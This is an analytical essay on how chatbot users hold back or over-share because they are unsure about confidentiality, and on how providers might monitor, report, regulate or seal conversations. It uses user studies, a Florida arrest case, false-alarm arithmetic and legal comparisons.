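People have more to withhold from a chatbot than from an encyclopedia. ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than emails, social media posts or their religious and political views, though less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, participants said that a chatbot's understanding and helpful replies led them to reveal more.

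*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who used chatbots for information about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbots' follow-up questions encouraged them to share details they would not have typed into other tools. The women were particularly worried about privacy on subjects such as abortion and sexually transmitted infections, with good reason, because police can subpoena chat records.

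Privacy concerns do not reliably make people stop using chatbots. Most participants in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* were unsure what happened to the mental health information they shared, but none wanted to give up their chatbot. The study probably understates the chilling effect, because it included only people who were still using chatbots and missed anyone who had already quit over the same doubts.

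*I had nobody to turn to* (2026) also covers people who chose not to use chatbots for personal advice. Several LGBTQ+ respondents hesitated to tell a chatbot about their identity, and one hesitated to share health information. Others felt safer with a chatbot than with a person. Someone who has not come out may have nobody else to ask, but also has the most to lose if the conversation is exposed. Knowing that a reviewer might read the chat could remove that person's main reason for using a chatbot.

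Some people confide elsewhere instead of keeping quiet. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude almost exclusively for mental health and wellness, because of ChatGPT's reputation and a belief that Anthropic protected users' data better. Others used temporary chats or a service that did not require an account. Harmless conversations can therefore move for the same reason as harmful ones, and the people who move may get less privacy than they expect, since providers can still review many temporary chats.

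Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Interviews can show why someone holds back, but a few dozen volunteers can't show how many users do. Surveys often ask about hypothetical situations. *LLMs for health* (2026), for example, described a scenario and had participants rate how likely they would be to share medical data and other personal information with a chatbot. People who say they would be careful may still share everything when they find a lump and are frightened.

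Like the surveys of users' expectations, these studies rarely separate fear of a human reviewer from other worries about privacy, so they don't show the added effect of a notice about review or police reports. A provider could measure that effect by showing such a notice to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half asked about health, legal trouble or relationships. Software could count the topics, so nobody would need to read the conversations.

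Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses of a chatbot, and leads others to reveal too much because they wrongly think it is private. His study examined policies and screens rather than users, so it can't show which mistake is more common. A clear notice could reduce both mistakes if it also stated what the provider does not do with users' chats.

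### A diary in Florida

A woman in Florida apparently made the second mistake. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes the arrest report. On 26 September 2026, the 30-year-old allegedly told Claude that she intended to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office and, early the next morning, mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages and escalated them to human reviewers, who reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at her home in Bonita Springs without incident.

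The sheriff told WINK News, a local outlet, that the user had said she used AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read her chats, though prosecutors could dispute that. She has been charged with, but not convicted of, making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida.

The arrest and the charge are on record, but the account of what happened inside Anthropic comes from the arrest report. When the story appeared in early October, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed how it handled her conversation. Its published policy allows it to give user information to the authorities without a legal order if it believes this may help prevent imminent death or physical harm. Tech Times UK notes that the policy does not prove Anthropic relied on it here.

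Commentators drew different lessons. Tech Times UK mainly warns readers not to treat a chatbot as a private journal. Wilkins is scathing about Anthropic in general, but sees a real conflict between privacy and prevention and concedes that the company was trying to avoid another case like Tumbler Ridge.

Whether a prominent notice would have helped depends largely on what the woman meant, which is unclear from the two messages. If she was planning an attack, the monitoring may have saved lives, and a notice might have led her to write the same words on paper, where nobody would have seen them. If she was venting, a notice could have spared her an arrest and a felony charge. The provider has to choose its notice before it knows whether a user is planning an attack or venting.

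A notice could also make it easier to prosecute a user for making threats. Someone who thought her chats were as private as a diary can argue that she did not threaten anybody. That argument is weaker if she saw a notice that people might read her words and pass them to the police.

### How many alarms would be false

If the arrest report is right, Anthropic's systems picked out one account from a very large number. People who plan violence are so rare that it is difficult to find them without also flagging many harmless people.

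In September 2026, OpenAI said its products had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 users of a service that size is planning violence, and that a classifier catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

In that case, 12,000 users are planning violence. The classifier flags 10,800 of them and misses 1,200. It also flags about 1.2 million harmless users. Only about 1 in 112 of its flags is correct, even though it ignores 99.9% of harmless users. The next table varies two of the assumptions.

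| Users planning violence | Harmless users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10,800 | 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 10,800 | 120,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1,080 | 120,000 | 0.9% |

A classifier that makes a tenth as many errors is therefore no better in practice if violent users are also a tenth as common. The results would be much worse if the 0.1% error rate applied to each conversation instead of each user. Someone with ten harmless conversations a week would then have about a 1% chance of a false flag every week.

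Human reviewers can remove most of these errors, but at five minutes a case, the flags in the first row would take about 100,000 hours a week to review, or some 2,500 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false ones, the police would receive 9,720 correct reports and 12,000 mistaken ones each week. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed only 0.1%, there would be 1,200 mistaken reports.

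OpenAI's actual referrals, about 16 a week in the third quarter of 2026, are far below these numbers. Perhaps far fewer than 1 in 100,000 users reveal a violent plan to a chatbot, or perhaps OpenAI's classifiers, reviewers and criteria exclude most of those who do. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

False flags probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers, victims who quote an abuser's threats, and people troubled by violent thoughts they would never act on. These people would also have the most reason to censor themselves after reading a monitoring notice. If false flags fell at random instead, about 5% of harmless users would receive at least one over a year of weekly use.

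When a reviewer checks a false flag, a stranger reads something private, even if they dismiss it. The harm is greater if the reviewer mistakenly refers the flag to the police, because armed officers may visit someone who is already in distress.

### Prevention, honesty and confidentiality

Monitoring might save lives. A chatbot can refuse to help with an attack but can't warn the intended victims, while a reviewer who sees the conversation can call the police. A company that could notice a threat but chose not to look would find that choice hard to defend to a victim's family.

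Whether to monitor and whether to tell users are separate questions. A provider that monitored in secret might learn of more threats, because people would speak more freely. But it would also be letting hundreds of millions of other users confide in it while they wrongly believed they weren't monitored. Honesty is a reason to tell users even if the notice deters nobody.

Consent is another reason to tell users about monitoring, since people can't agree to something they don't know about. Technology companies usually claim consent on the basis of their privacy policies. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) reports that critics often question whether that is legally sufficient. A notice in the chat window would be a better but still imperfect basis for consent. Someone who can't afford a therapist and has nobody else to talk to may accept monitoring because the alternative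 is no help.

Not everything that people stop saying after reading a monitoring notice is the fault of the notice. A user who stops sharing a diagnosis after learning that staff might see it is making a better-informed choice, and though the lost conversation may still do harm, that harm comes from the monitoring. The notice adds harm of its own if it exaggerates the monitoring. A person who concludes that any mention of violence leads to a police visit will avoid far more than the actual risk justifies.

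Safety is also part of the case for confidentiality. People tell doctors and lawyers things they would tell nobody else because they expect secrecy. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may look for help only if he is sure it won't lead to a call to the police. If a monitoring notice keeps him from disclosing those thoughts, the chatbot can't direct him to help and the provider gets no warning.

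But professional secrecy has limits. In many American states, therapists may or must act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and good therapists explain this at the start. They also know the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, whereas a reviewer at an AI company has only the text. The comparison therefore supports a narrow exception that the provider explains in advance more than it supports a broad search through everyone's conversations.

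Even a small effect on ordinary users matters because there are so many of them. Suppose a notice leads 1% of the 1.2 billion users to drop one harmless question a week, and makes a tenth of the 12,000 violent users give up their plans. That is 12 million lost questions a week and 1,200 abandoned plans, or 10,000 questions a week for each plan. Most people would accept that exchange if the questions were trivial. It is harder to judge if some of the questions were about chest pain or a violent husband, or if many of the 1,200 took their plans to another chatbot.

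The stress and resentment that some monitored employees feel are probably a smaller cost among chatbot users.

### Three ways to regulate monitoring

American providers mostly decide for themselves how to balance these interests. De Mello Barreto compares this arrangement with two others, both with precedents in American law.

| Model | Precedent | What the company must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
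| Voluntary monitoring | Current law on electronic communications | Nothing, though it may monitor and may report emergencies | Banned users can move to another provider, which hears nothing |
| Duty to report | Law on child sexual abuse material | Report what it finds, without having to search | Companies may stop looking |
| Duty to keep records | Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 | Keep certain records and report certain activity | Chats reveal much more than bank transactions |

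A duty to report would let a central body warn other companies about a dangerous user. California nearly adopted a version of this in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. American courts have accepted duties to report abuse material because companies remain free not to search for it, so the searches they do make count as private rather than government searches.

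A company that would rather not know about threats could use the same freedom to move its models onto users' devices or encrypt conversations so that its own staff can't read them. Meta, for example, reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook pages, but it can't scan encrypted WhatsApp messages. If AI companies made these changes, a law meant to increase reports could reduce them.

The Supreme Court upheld banks' record-keeping duties in 1974. It noted that the government still needed legal process to see the records, that the law covered particular kinds of transaction, and that the records were clearly connected to fighting crime. De Mello Barreto doubts that this reasoning would protect a law that required companies to record every chat. In 2018, the court gave stronger protection to phone location data, partly because it is so revealing. Chatbot conversations can reveal a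 person's thoughts directly.

He therefore suggests strict limits on any compulsory scheme. Software would look only for signs of a few catastrophic crimes, such as building a biological weapon or hacking critical infrastructure. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and they would have to delete data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could not use the data for lesser offences. Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not gradually expand, and users could sue over improper access.

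These limits would protect most people well but would probably exclude the Florida case and Tumbler Ridge, since a shooting by one person is neither biological nor digital warfare. Extending the list to any threat of violence would cover both cases but would also bring back most of the false alarms. With either list, a law would help ordinary users because companies could state the legal limit in their notices and could not quietly loosen it a few months later.

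### Designs that protect ordinary users

A provider can make monitoring less intrusive without waiting for a law. One method is aggregate analysis, in which software sorts conversations by topic and staff see only totals and general summaries. If staff could see only topics that at least 1,000 accounts had raised, they might still notice a new type of romance scam and train a classifier to recognise it, but they would not see one woman's messages about a sheriff's office.

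Aggregate analysis protects users by not identifying them, so it can't be used to ban or report anyone. It suits misuse that many people commit in similar ways, like fraud and cheating, but is nearly useless against a lone attacker. Unusual topics also need care, because a summary that mentions a rare illness in a small town could identify the patient even without a name.

With a narrow referral threshold, a provider can still act on individual threats, but only in the clearest cases. In the earlier example, suppose the provider sets a stricter threshold, so that the classifier catches only 50% of users who are planning violence but wrongly flags only 0.001% of the rest. It would flag 6,000 people correctly and 12,000 wrongly. A third of the flags would be right, compared with fewer than 1% before, and reviewers would read the chats of about 1.2 million fewer people. But the classifier would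 miss 6,000 people who are planning violence, instead of 1,200.

How many intrusions are worth one more warning is a value judgment. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, accepting more mistaken reports in return for fewer missed threats. A provider can set these criteria separately from its threshold for having staff read chats, so either can be strict while the other is loose. A provider that wants to reassure harmless users has to be clear about both, since some people object to being reported to the police and others to having staff read their chats.

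Christakis proposes a more ambitious design, Sealed Mode, in which a provider would offer a clearly labelled space for sensitive subjects, such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". The provider would not train models on these conversations or use them for advertising, and it would keep any personalisation separate from the rest of the account. It would also delete the data on a strict schedule, keep human review to a minimum, and use cryptography to restrict what its staff could see. Users would rely less on the company's promises because the system itself would prevent most access.

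A sealed service would help the people with the most reason to hold back. For example, the LGBTQ+ respondents who would not tell a chatbot about their identity could ask questions there. A blunt monitoring notice on the ordinary service would also do less harm, because it could direct people to the sealed service for private matters.

However, someone planning violence could use the same space. In the four-option model, Sealed Mode could be a substitute with almost the same quality, q, and almost no cost of moving, m. The AI could still refuse harmful requests there and suggest a crisis line, but reviewers would see little or nothing. A topic label would not keep such people out, because they can describe a violent plan as a wellbeing problem and may sincerely think of it as one.

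Christakis wants his recommendations to preserve safety monitoring, and he acknowledges that they need testing. He does not specify the architecture, so a provider would have to decide how much review "minimised" allows. The provider could run a classifier inside the sealed system and release a conversation to staff only if it appeared to contain an imminent threat to someone's life. That would probably flag a message like the one in Florida, along with some from harmless people who write like that when angry. The mode would then not be fully sealed, and the provider would have to say so on the label, before users started typing.
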